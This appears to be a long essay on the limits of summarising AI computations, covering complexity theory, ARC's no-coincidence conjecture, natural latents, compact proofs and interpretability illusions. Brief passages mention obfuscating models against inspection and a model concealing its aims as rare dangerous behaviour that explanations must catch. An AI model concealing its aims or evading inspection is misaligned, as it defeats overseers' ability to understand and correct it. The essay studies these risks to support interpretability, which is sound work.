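The shortest description of something is often hard to read. Logicians usually work with several connectives, such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that a single connective meaning "not both" can define them all, and Jean Nicod later reduced the usual axioms for reasoning with them to one. The philosopher Paul Humphreys used this system as an example of unification that does not increase understanding. With ↑ for "not both", "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and even a compact version of "A if and only if B" is (A↑B)↑((A↑A)↑(B↑B)). Queloz and Beckmann call this a false economy for everyday reasoning, because the shorter rules make every statement longer, but a real discovery for someone who wants to understand logic itself.

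A short description, like the program that prints pi, can also take too long to use. Chaitin (2002), in *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity, complexity and irreducibility*, writes that simple laws need not make it quick or easy to work out what will happen, and that he doesn't care how long a minimum-size program takes to run. Running time does matter to a human reader, however. The search program for the Pythagorean triples theorem, together with the code that states the problem, is a very short description of the proof it writes, but a computer would have to repeat the whole search to recover the proof.

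Another problem with the shortest programs is that they look almost random. If such a program contained a sizable pattern, one could use the pattern to write a shorter version, even counting the instructions for unpacking it. Human readers depend on the kind of repetition that such compression removes. They need familiar words, names for intermediate ideas, and examples they could in principle have worked out themselves. A summary must be short enough for a person to read, but a good one will usually be longer than the shortest possible version.

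## Whether a short account of a large computation must exist

A summary that a person can read must be much shorter than the computation it describes, and nothing guarantees that such a summary exists. Most strings of symbols have no short description. A theorem from 2026 sets a similar limit on explanations of AI systems that perform well in a complicated world. Results from computer science also suggest that a short account may be infeasible to find even when one exists. The main opposing argument starts from mathematicians' expectation that a very unlikely-looking fact has a reason.

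### Most strings cannot get shorter

There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter ones: four of two bits, two of one bit, and the empty string. At least one three-bit string therefore has no shorter description, however the descriptions are assigned. The same argument works at any length. There are 2^n strings of n bits but only 2^(n−9) − 1 descriptions that are at least 10 bits shorter, so fewer than 1 string in 512 can be shortened that much. Fewer than one in 600 billion billion billion can be shortened by 100 bits or more.

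This applies to any fixed language, including English. It would also apply to a more capable AI system, because the count doesn't depend on who writes the descriptions.

But a typical string in this count looks like a record of coin flips, and few people want a summary of one. The computations people want to understand usually come from a much shorter program and input. For example, the sorting program and its list of names are enough to regenerate the whole trace.

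The parameters of a neural network are a harder case. If someone could repeat a training run exactly, the training code, the dataset and the random starting values would describe the finished network. The code is short, but the dataset is usually much larger than the network. A counting argument cannot show whether a shorter description exists, and Chaitin's result on elegant programs means that nobody could expect to prove that a particular large network has no shorter equivalent.

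### What a faithful explanation has to contain

Suzuki and Wang prove a result about AI systems that are good at something, which random strings are not. They measure a system's performance on a question x by the probability Q(y|x) that it gives to the right answer y. The log-loss, −log₂ Q(y|x), is 0 bits if the system is certain of the right answer and 1 bit if it gives that answer a probability of one half. They measure the difficulty of the question by C(y|x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the answer when given the question. If L is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how the system responds to x, then

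−log₂ Q(y|x) + L + 2 log₂(L + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

where c is a fixed number that does not depend on the system, the question or the answer.

The proof turns the explanation into a program. Anyone who has a completely faithful explanation can calculate the system's probabilities and then give likely answers short codes and unlikely answers long ones, as in the coin example. The code for the right answer is about as long as the log-loss. Together, the explanation and the code determine the answer, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest program that produces it. The logarithmic term is the extra length needed to mark where the explanation ends.

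Suppose the shortest program for an answer has 10,000 bits and the system's log-loss is 2,000 bits. Ignoring c, the explanation must have at least 7,975 bits, or about 1,140 characters at seven bits each. That is roughly 200 words, which takes a minute to read. For one short reply, the minimum set by the inequality can never be much higher than this, because a program can always print the answer outright, so C(y|x) cannot be much greater than the answer's length.

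An explanation must contain more information when it has to cover many questions, since a long list of questions can count as a single input. Suppose the list has a million unrelated factual questions, each answer contains 10 bits that nobody could work out from the questions, and the system loses only 1 bit on each. The explanation must then supply about 9 million bits. In plain text, that is around 230,000 words, or 16 hours of reading. An explanation covering a billion such questions would take eight years of full-time reading.

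Suzuki and Wang point out that the theorem also applies to a long explanation with a simple pattern, because a short program could generate it and would count as a short explanation. They conclude that high performance in a complex environment rules out an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful, and that in most applications people should give up complete faithfulness. The theorem does not limit partly faithful explanations, which they leave to future work.

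They also ignore running time, so a short program counts as a short explanation even if it takes a million years to produce an answer. The shortest usable explanation could therefore be far longer than the inequality requires.

The constant c also weakens the inequality, because it becomes more negative as the fixed program that turns an explanation into probabilities gets longer. A program that could follow ordinary English would probably be enormous. It would also contain many facts, so an explanation written for it could leave those facts out. The inequality therefore sets a minimum length for conveying the information that a system has and its reader lacks.

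### Randomness and fixed facts

A more serious objection is that the answers may be complex because they are random. Suppose the task is to predict 1,000 fair coin flips. The shortest program that outputs the results will usually be about 1,000 bits long, but even a perfect system has a log-loss of 1,000 bits, because it can only give each outcome a probability of one half. The two sides of the inequality are then about equal without any explanation, so L can be tiny. This is the right result, because "the flips are fair and independent" is a short and completely faithful explanation of that system.

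Much of the complexity of a chatbot's replies may be of this kind, because a good answer could take many forms and the choice among them is partly arbitrary. Suzuki and Wang anticipate the objection and answer that log-loss and complexity need not be close. They prove that the average complexity of the answers can exceed their entropy (the lowest average log-loss any system could achieve) by any amount. In their example, the environment has only one question, and its answer is always the same long, patternless string. Nothing in this environment is random, so a system can achieve a log-loss of zero, but a completely faithful explanation of that system has to contain the whole string.

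This proves that such environments exist, but does not show how much the real one resembles them. Names, dates and the spellings of irregular words are like the fixed string, because they are arbitrary but do not change. The wording of a friendly email is more like the coin flips. Nobody can measure how much of the real environment is of each kind, and Suzuki and Wang concede that there is little hope of computing their measure of complexity in practice. They rely on the hypothesis that no short program will ever match the true relation between questions and good answers, and cite the poor quality of machine-written text before large language models. This evidence is suggestive, but it shows only that earlier researchers did not find such a program.

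A system can also perform well in a complex environment without being complex itself. In another construction, Suzuki and Wang start from a simple set of probabilities and move a tiny amount from one outcome to another, choosing as one of the outcomes a string with no short description. An exact description of the new probabilities has to identify that string, but a system that ignores the change will still predict almost perfectly, and its explanation can be short. So if most of the world's complexity consisted of details like this, a system could perform well and still have a short, completely faithful explanation.

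### Knowledge of the world

Lillicrap and Kording argue that what a person knows consists largely of details that matter. In their example, an adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. No general principle yields these facts. They cite an estimate that people recognise about 30,000 categories of object, and suggest that what a person knows about each could take up megabytes, and certainly takes more than a few bytes. At 100 bytes each, this knowledge would fill about three long novels. At one megabyte each, it would come to more than five billion words, or nearly five working lives of reading.

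They make a similar point about skill. In tic-tac-toe the three rules are all a player needs, but in Go the useful rules seem to have a heavy tail, meaning that however many a player has learned, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better. Authors have long tried to distil the game into instructional books, with limited success. A system that could both play Go and recognise objects should be harder to compress than one that does only one of these, because it has to contain both skills.

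Their evidence about actual networks is limited and dates from 2019. They report that researchers could not readily compress networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not understand the compressed versions. A person could look at 100,000 numbers in about 28 hours at one per second, so length was probably not the main obstacle to understanding those networks.

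Lillicrap and Kording recommend describing how a network came about, because the recipe for training it is short enough to follow. People can use the recipe to build variants or predict the effects of changing it. The training data would still be too large to convey, but a reader would know how the network turned it into abilities.

This is good advice for someone who wants to build a better network, but it is much less useful for finding out why a particular network refused a loan application, or whether it will give dangerous advice when a user sounds upset. The recipe explains the training computation, and the answers to those questions lie in the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording present their view as a conjecture. They suggest looking for a proof that people cannot understand networks trained on complex tasks, and allow that a future AI system might understand such networks even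 if people never can.

### Computations with no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict their outcome substantially faster than by carrying out every step. One of his examples, rule 30, is a row of black and white cells that update simultaneously at each step. A cell becomes black if its left neighbour was black and both the cell and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. Otherwise it becomes white.

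If you start from a single black cell, the middle cell is black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and so on, with no apparent pattern. Nobody knows a quick way to find its colour after a billion steps, though nobody has proved that there isn't one.

Other questions about rule 30 are easy. At every step, the cell just beyond each end of the pattern turns black, so a reader can work out without running the rule that after a million steps the pattern is 2,000,001 cells wide, with a black cell at each end. A process can therefore be irreducible for some questions and simple for others.

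Irreducibility also concerns predicting a result before the computation has produced it. Once a computer has done the work, a summary can include the result. Heule and colleagues, for example, could report the result of their long search in a sentence. Someone who wants a language model's reply can likewise run the model. Irreducibility matters more when a reader wants to use the summary to predict new cases by hand. If the process has no shortcut, a summary can't provide one, but it may still describe features that hold in every case, such as the width of the pattern.

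### Accounts that nobody can find

Even when a short account exists, finding it may take too long. In the oldest result of this kind, published in 1953, the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs or none have it.

No AI summariser can always tell whether a program correctly sorts a list. If one could, it could also tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. This is because a sorting routine can be added to any program so that it starts only when the program finishes. The combined program sorts lists if and only if the original program finishes, so a summariser that could tell whether the combination sorts lists could also tell whether the original finishes.

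Rice's theorem rules out a summariser that always gives a correct answer for every program. It allows one that sometimes returns "unknown", or one that works only on the programs people actually write. The theorem also does not apply directly to a neural network with a fixed number of layers and a maximum length of reply, because such a network always finishes. In principle one could test the network on every input, but a prompt of just 20 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^100 forms, far too many to test in practice.

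Cryptographers have found ways to obfuscate a program, which means rewriting it so that it gives the same outputs but its text is of no practical help in working out how it produces them. The security of these methods depends on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. According to Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, someone could in the worst case obfuscate an arbitrary AI model in this way. The original program may then be a good short account of the obfuscated one, but no feasible method would recover it. A reader could still run the obfuscated program and describe what it does on the inputs they try.

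Developers do not usually obfuscate their models, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything as hard to read. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied a problem closer to what researchers do in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024). A circuit is a part of a network that accounts for some behaviour, and researchers usually want the smallest one. A network with 100 components has more than 10^30 possible parts, so a computer that checked a billion a second would need 40 trillion years to try them all.

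A clever method might avoid trying them all, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that, given standard assumptions in computer science, no method is efficient on every network for many versions of the problem. Some versions stay hard even if an approximate answer is enough. They also found more modest questions that a computer can answer efficiently. As with obfuscation, the hardness results concern the worst case, and the networks that training produces could be much easier.

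### Why unlikely facts should have reasons

The argument for expecting explanations is less formal. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has asked why mathematicians often believe statements that nobody has proved. One of his examples, discussed in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, is that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of pi. There is no known reason why one digit should be favoured. If 3 made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect there to be an explanation. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

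A real example involves prime numbers, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Apart from 2, each is either one more or one less than a multiple of 4. Up to 100, 13 are one less and 11 are one more, and in a certain sense this lead persists, though one might expect equal numbers of both. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture.

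Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that looks for explanations of how neural networks behave, apply the same reasoning to trained networks. A trained network predicts text well, whereas one with random parameters predicts it very badly. They believe something about the trained network's parameters must explain its success, which would otherwise be an outrageous coincidence.

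The principle does not imply that everything has a reason. Jacob Hilton, who works at the center, gives the example of a possibility that takes 10 bits to specify and should occur 1% of the time. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so about 10 of them should occur by chance. The principle applies when such things happen much more often than chance predicts. It does not imply, for instance, that there is a special reason why the Pythagorean triples problem first fails at exactly 7,825. The conditions get tighter as the list grows, so it may be no surprise that a valid division eventually becomes impossible, and there has to be some first number at which it does.

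### Arguments weaker than proofs

To make this precise, we need to say what counts as a reason. Requiring a proof would be too strict, since people can understand why primes behave as they do without one. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a theory of heuristic arguments, which support an estimate without guaranteeing it. A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It treats the parts of a problem as unrelated until it is given an argument that they are connected.

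Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this by estimating the sum of 20 digits: the sixth digit after the decimal point of √101, of √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, the estimate for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 through 9, so the estimate of the sum is 90. An argument showing that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and another showing that the digit for √102 is 4 lowers it to 90. Once the arguments cover every root, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

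Similarly, an argument about a neural network would describe structure in the parameters that changes the estimate of the network's average performance, or of how often it makes a certain mistake. An explanation would be good if it led the estimator to predict the surprising behaviour.

No one has built a satisfactory general estimator. Christiano and colleagues argue that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it could use the prediction to correct them. They show that meeting one version of this requirement exactly is computationally intractable, even for a simple-looking problem about products of random quantities. Approximate versions are feasible under some assumptions, but the general case remains open.

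### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center has turned Gowers's principle into a conjecture about circuits, which are networks of simple gates acting on bits carried by wires. In a reversible circuit, every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so the whole circuit can run backwards. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n wires, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a checking program V with the following behaviour. It receives a circuit C and a string π, called the advice, and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the combined size of C and π.

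- For every C with the property P(C), there is some advice π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice exists.

The advice serves as an explanation, and V checks it. With n = 1 there are three wires and eight inputs, four of which end in 0. The property requires all four to give outputs ending in 1. If the circuit shuffled the eight strings at random, this would happen one time in 70. A circuit that flips every bit has the property, since 000 becomes 111, 010 becomes 101, 100 becomes 011 and 110 becomes 001. The advice could be a note that the last wire goes through a gate that flips its bit.

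With n = 10 there are 30 wires, and about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a random shuffle, each of these would have about one chance in 1,024 of giving an output that ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,000 such outputs. The chance of getting none is about e^(−1024), or 1 in 10^445. The bit-flipping circuit still has the property, for the same reason as before. With n = 100, no computer could test all of the roughly 10^60 inputs, but the reason is no harder to check.

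The hard cases are circuits that have the property for much less obvious reasons. The conjecture implies that a single checking program can handle all of them.

The 99% figure allows V to accept some circuits by mistake. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. A circuit that leaves its first n wires unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n has about a 37% chance of having the property. V must accept every such circuit that has it, and may have to do so based only on the fact that n wires are unchanged. In that case, V will also accept many similar circuits that lack the property.

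Even if the conjecture is true, the explanations could be very long, because "polynomial" allows advice longer than the circuit itself. The center's researchers suspect that advice roughly proportional to the size of the circuit would be enough, but by their definition a random circuit with n = 100 has a million gates. They want explanations that a computer can use, for example to estimate the risk of a rare failure, rather than ones that people can understand, because they don't think it safe to assume that the important structure inside a network will make sense to humans. The conjecture therefore supports the claim that surprising behaviour has a checkable reason, but gives little support for expecting that reason to be short.

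### Progress and doubts

There is little evidence for the conjecture so far. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, those with the property had a very obvious structure that explained it, but small circuits have little room for anything subtle. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. This makes it more important whether the conjecture is true, but doesn't make it more likely to be true.

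Dunbar and Aaronson brought the question closer to neural networks. Calling a rare property a coincidence requires a baseline in which different inputs give nearly independent outputs. They showed that very wide networks with random parameters provide one, but only with the right activation function, the formula a network applies to each number between layers. This function must be nonlinear and must average zero when its inputs follow a standard bell curve. A common choice called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has an average above zero, and outputs for different inputs become more and more alike as the network gets deeper. Subtracting about 0.4 from every ReLU result brings the average to zero and corrects this.

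Dunbar and Aaronson's proposed coincidence is that no input in a chosen set makes every output negative. If a network had ten outputs whose signs behaved like coin flips, each input would make them all negative about one time in 1,024. The chance that none of 10,000 inputs did so would be about 1 in 17,500. Dunbar and Aaronson did not prove or disprove the conjecture for these networks. Their analysis relies on an approximation, and for most activation functions it requires the width to grow exponentially with the depth. The result provides a test for untrained networks that researchers could later extend to trained ones.

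They think a proof of the conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, while a refutation would suggest that inscrutable circuits are common and that AI models probably contain some. The Alignment Research Center has said that a refutation might lead it to change direction. It also warns that its wording of the conjecture could turn out to be true or false for uninteresting reasons. The informal note *refuting NCP* predicts that the principle will hold for many roughly compressible systems, for dull reasons, but fail in general.

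In 2025 the center adopted a more concrete goal, described in *Competing with sampling*. It aims to estimate a network's average output better by analysing the parameters than by running the network on many random inputs, which is the usual method. This goal is based on the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation* describes the principle as the conjecture that for anything one can estimate by random sampling, some method that exploits the network's structure does at least as well.

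Researchers have had some success with simple networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimating the average output of wide random networks without running them, and more accurately than sampling does. Random networks are in a way the easiest case, because they have learned nothing that needs explaining. According to the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the programme still needs tools that identify structure as training adds it to the parameters, and a way to handle realistic inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT.

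Finding the explanations may be the hardest part. In an earlier article, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) called this the natural candidate for its main technical risk, because there was no simple reason to think it feasible. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher explains why they became sceptical of the programme. One difficulty raised in the discussion of *Obstacles* is that an explanation of limited size cannot cover everything a network does. It would have to include rare but dangerous behaviour, such as a model concealing its aims, which may hardly affect performance, and leave out countless quirks that affect performance just as little. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied that it had much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

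## What a partial summary keeps and what it loses

A neural network with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits. A 10,000-word report about it, at seven bits per character, takes up about 400,000 bits, so the network is about 40 million times larger. A readable account of such a network can't be completely faithful, so its writer has to decide what to leave out.

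Sarkar (2022) argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that this ratio must keep growing. Too much information overwhelms readers, so explanations cannot grow as fast as models do. For a network with 7 billion parameters, the ratio would be only 280,000 to one. Pictures sometimes convey more than text, but for any one form of explanation, a larger model means more compression. Sarkar concludes that explanations will keep losing detail and moving further from the predictions they are meant to explain.

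The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the ratio measures only the number of bits, not their importance. Sarkar mentions the hypothesis that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. He also points out that the equations of fluid flow work well for many purposes even though they ignore individual particles. A reader loses nothing useful when a summary omits details that don't affect the answers to their questions.

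### Faithful for which questions

Sarkar gives the example of a boy who has eaten his brother's share of dessert. If his mother asks why, "because I was hungry" may be true, but she wants to know what justified it. "Because he stole a sausage from me first" answers that question, even though it leaves out nearly everything that happened in the boy's head.

One can measure a summary's faithfulness by choosing a set of questions, getting the right answers from the computation, and counting how often a reader who has only the summary gives the same answers. The same summary can do well on one set of questions and badly on another.

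*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned to detect two features of its input, one easy and one hard. The researchers simplified the network's activations by keeping only their top principal components, which are the directions in which the activations vary most. With two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was no better than chance until the researchers kept at least four. Someone who studied only the two-component version would therefore see that the network could detect the easy feature but wrongly conclude that it could not detect the hard one.

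The result also depends on how much each question counts. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, a summary that left out that advice could be right about 99.99% of conversations and still be useless to someone deciding whether the chatbot is safe.

### Why a gas is easy to summarise

Four litres of air at room temperature contain about 10^23 molecules. Writing down their positions, with three 16-bit numbers for each molecule, would take about 5 × 10^24 bits. But a physicist can calculate the pressure on the container's walls from only the number of molecules N, the temperature T and the volume V. The ideal gas law gives the pressure as NkT/V, where k is a fixed constant. For this container, that is about 101,000 pascals, or normal atmospheric pressure.

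The omission is harmless because the pressure comes from an enormous number of tiny impacts. Some molecules hit the wall harder than average and others more gently, but over so many impacts the differences almost cancel. With 10^23 molecules, the pressure varies randomly by roughly a few parts in a trillion. The molecules also collide so often that their exact starting positions soon have no noticeable effect on anything a person would measure.

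These reasons apply only to some questions. Temperature and volume, for example, don't help predict where a particular molecule will be one second from now.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, try to state in general terms what makes a quantity like temperature a good summary. A latent is a quantity that isn't observed directly but is used to explain observations. They call a latent Λ natural for a set of observations X₁, X₂ and so on if it meets two conditions.

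- Mediation: the observations are independent given Λ. For two observations, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each observation on its own is enough to work out Λ.

For example, the observations could be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Temperature approximately meets both conditions. You can find it by measuring either chunk, and once you know it, learning the positions of the molecules in one chunk gives you almost no more information about the other.

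Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two chunks but explain them with different latents, both of which satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is also redundant, then Bob's latent determines it. This is because any information one chunk gives about the other must go through Bob's latent, and Alice's latent can be recovered from either chunk. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that the guarantee requires redundancy, since Bob could use the entire state of either chunk as his latent, and Alice's latent would then have to be recoverable from that chunk alone.

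Both results still hold approximately when the conditions do. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. She can usually tell from the second batch whether heads or tails was more common in the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave her with an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about which was more common in the first batch.

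A natural latent contains all the information that one part of a system provides about another, and nothing that could be left out. It would be well suited to answering questions about how the parts are related. In principle, someone with different concepts could also translate it into their own.

But neural networks and programs may not have many useful natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist. If Carol had flipped the coin only once in each batch, the two results would still be related through the coin's bias, but neither would be enough to estimate it accurately. A gas meets the conditions because collisions quickly destroy every other connection between distant chunks, but the parts of a network need not behave this way.

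Redundancy also rules out anything that appears in only one place. A reader may most need to know that one line of a large program is wrong, but nobody could work that out from the rest of the program. Similarly, if a network stored a million unrelated facts in a million separate places, those places would already be independent, so an empty summary would satisfy both conditions.

The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions and divide up the observations in the same way, but people often want a summary of a network because they cannot predict what it will do. Wentworth and Lorell note that even when a translation exists, the two sides must still work out which words refer to which latents. They cite evidence that different networks tend to develop similar internal representations, which gives some reason for optimism, but they do not test their conditions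 on a trained network.

### Compact proofs

A good mechanistic summary of a network should make the network's performance easier to prove. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to measure the quality of explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

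The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. This took about 140 trillion operations per network and gave the exact figure, but it required no understanding of how the network worked. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work at all. One can also stop partway, as Gross explains in the podcast interview *40* (Filan, 2025). Running the network on half the inputs can prove a lower bound of up to 50%. An explanation is useful if it allows a better guarantee for the same amount of work.

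Gross and colleagues found that the networks all work in much the same way. A transformer's attention mechanism gives each item in the input a weight that determines how much it affects the output. In these networks, each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it, so 60 gets about 40 times the weight of 57. The network then copies the most heavily weighted numbers to its output.

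The researchers turned this explanation into 101 ways of proving a minimum accuracy without running every input. Each combines a program that calculates the minimum from the network's parameters with a general argument that the result never exceeds the true accuracy. One checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, because if the network is right on all the relevant inputs of this kind, it must also be right on the inputs that mix them. This proof took about 34 million operations and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. The same number of operations would run the network on only about four of the 16.8 million inputs.

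| Proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one step that relies on some quantities hardly varying | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are no less accurate in the last row than in the first. The guarantee falls because each proof must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. Among proofs of the same type, Gross and colleagues found that networks that fitted the explanation more closely tended to get better guarantees. The gap between the guarantee and the true accuracy is therefore a rough measure of how much the explanation has missed.

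In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used the method to compare explanations. Their networks had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had given two accounts of how such networks do this, but Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either. They found structure that both accounts had missed, and their fuller explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time it took to run every input. The checking program does not rely on the explanation being correct, so a wrong explanation can lead to a weak guarantee but not a false one.

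Scaling up has proved difficult. Gross estimates that running a network on every possible input takes about a minute when the input is four numbers, but would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4 when it is 20 numbers, so proofs about larger networks have to rely on explanations instead. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of a network's matrices separately, each simplification was quite accurate, and the small errors mostly did not reinforce one another. But nobody could explain why, so the researchers had to assume in their proof that the errors did reinforce one another. This made their estimate of the total error orders of magnitude too high, and the resulting guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small, and suggest settling for heuristic arguments instead of proofs.

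Someone also had to write each proof by hand. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to a type of layer that the first networks lacked, but again for a single simple task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to automate the proof-writing in principle. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the activations at all of a model's layers as combinations of a limited set of features. The proof treats each feature separately, so it accumulates errors wherever features interact.

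The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful guarantees for some individual layers but not for the whole model. By penalising interactions during training, they raised the strongest feature's average share of the input to each neuron (a single unit within a layer) from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. In 2025 Gross said he had found no fundamental obstacle to scaling up, but in 2026 the method still could not prove anything useful about a complete language model, even a tiny one.

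A compact proof is one that a computer can check quickly, but a person may still be unable to read it. A proof made from a crosscoder lists the active features for every example in the dataset, and that list could be enormous. A guarantee of 95% accuracy also leaves the behavior on the other 5% of inputs unknown, unless someone writes another proof about those.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

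Researchers usually test a simplified account of a network on inputs like the ones they used to find it. Suppose a network has learned to check whether brackets match, and someone summarises it as counting the opening and closing brackets of each type. The summary correctly predicts that the network will accept "([])" and reject "([]". But it wrongly predicts that the network will accept "([)]", where the counts are equal but the brackets cross. If the test set contains no strings like this, the summary will get a perfect score.

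Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers on artificial languages of balanced brackets and on code completion. They then simplified the models by keeping only the main directions of variation or by grouping similar activations. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input but less well on several new kinds. In some cases, the original model handled the new inputs correctly and the simplified version did not.

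In other cases, the simplified version did better than the original. This may be the more dangerous mistake, because a reader relying on the simplified version would expect the real network to handle inputs it actually gets wrong.

It is also hard to test which parts of a network a summary can safely omit. Disabling a part may change little even if the network normally uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that later parts of a network can partly compensate for the missing one, and that the amount of compensation varies from input to input.

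More recently, researchers have tried to find accounts that depend less on the choice of examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) looks for the circuit behind a behaviour on randomly thinned versions of a dataset, and makes no decision about components for which the results are not clear enough. The method guarantees that the circuit would stay the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset. In experiments, these circuits were smaller than those found by ordinary methods and worked better on unfamiliar data. But the guarantee covers only changes to the examples used to find the circuit, so the better performance might not hold for every kind of new input.

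### Several accounts of one network

More than one account of a network may fit its outputs on every possible input. Suppose a network takes two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It might calculate "A or B" and "A and B", then subtract the second from the first. Or it might calculate "A but not B" and "B but not A", then add them. Both accounts give the right output for all four possible inputs.

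The difference matters to someone who wants to change the network, but not to someone who only wants to predict its output. If the first account is right, disabling the part that calculates "A and B" will make the network output 1 when both inputs are 1, but if the second is right, the network has no such part.

Looking inside a network may not be enough to single out one explanation of what it computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. They found that several different circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Intervening on the network's internal values did not always identify one algorithm either, because several algorithms passed this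 test.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network's behaviour has one ideal explanation, determined by its internal structure. They distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. The second standard is stricter and should rule out many rival explanations. It helps less with short summaries, because a summary that omits nearly all the activations can match only the few it covers, and several different summaries might do that equally well.

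Rival accounts can also be incomplete versions of the same explanation. Wu and colleagues argue that this is partly true of the two earlier accounts of their networks, since their own explanation combines findings from both. Hu and colleagues add that accounts may differ in their details but agree at a higher level. They cite studies in which the components that carried out a task changed with training or model size, while the overall algorithm stayed fairly consistent. A summary at that higher level might be both shorter and more reliable than a detailed one.

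In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks work in the same way, without choosing an account of how either one works. They create variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect the behaviour in question. They check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. A score near 1 means the comparison does not distinguish the two networks.

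Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks they had built by hand to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the designs sorted the list and two counted its entries. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. They then tested two families of older language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Scores within the two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them.

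If this works more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one that works the same way. Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model, for example, matched one with 160 million parameters on this task. But someone would still have to explain the smaller model, and the match might not extend to other tasks.

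## Whether people can grasp the concepts a summary needs

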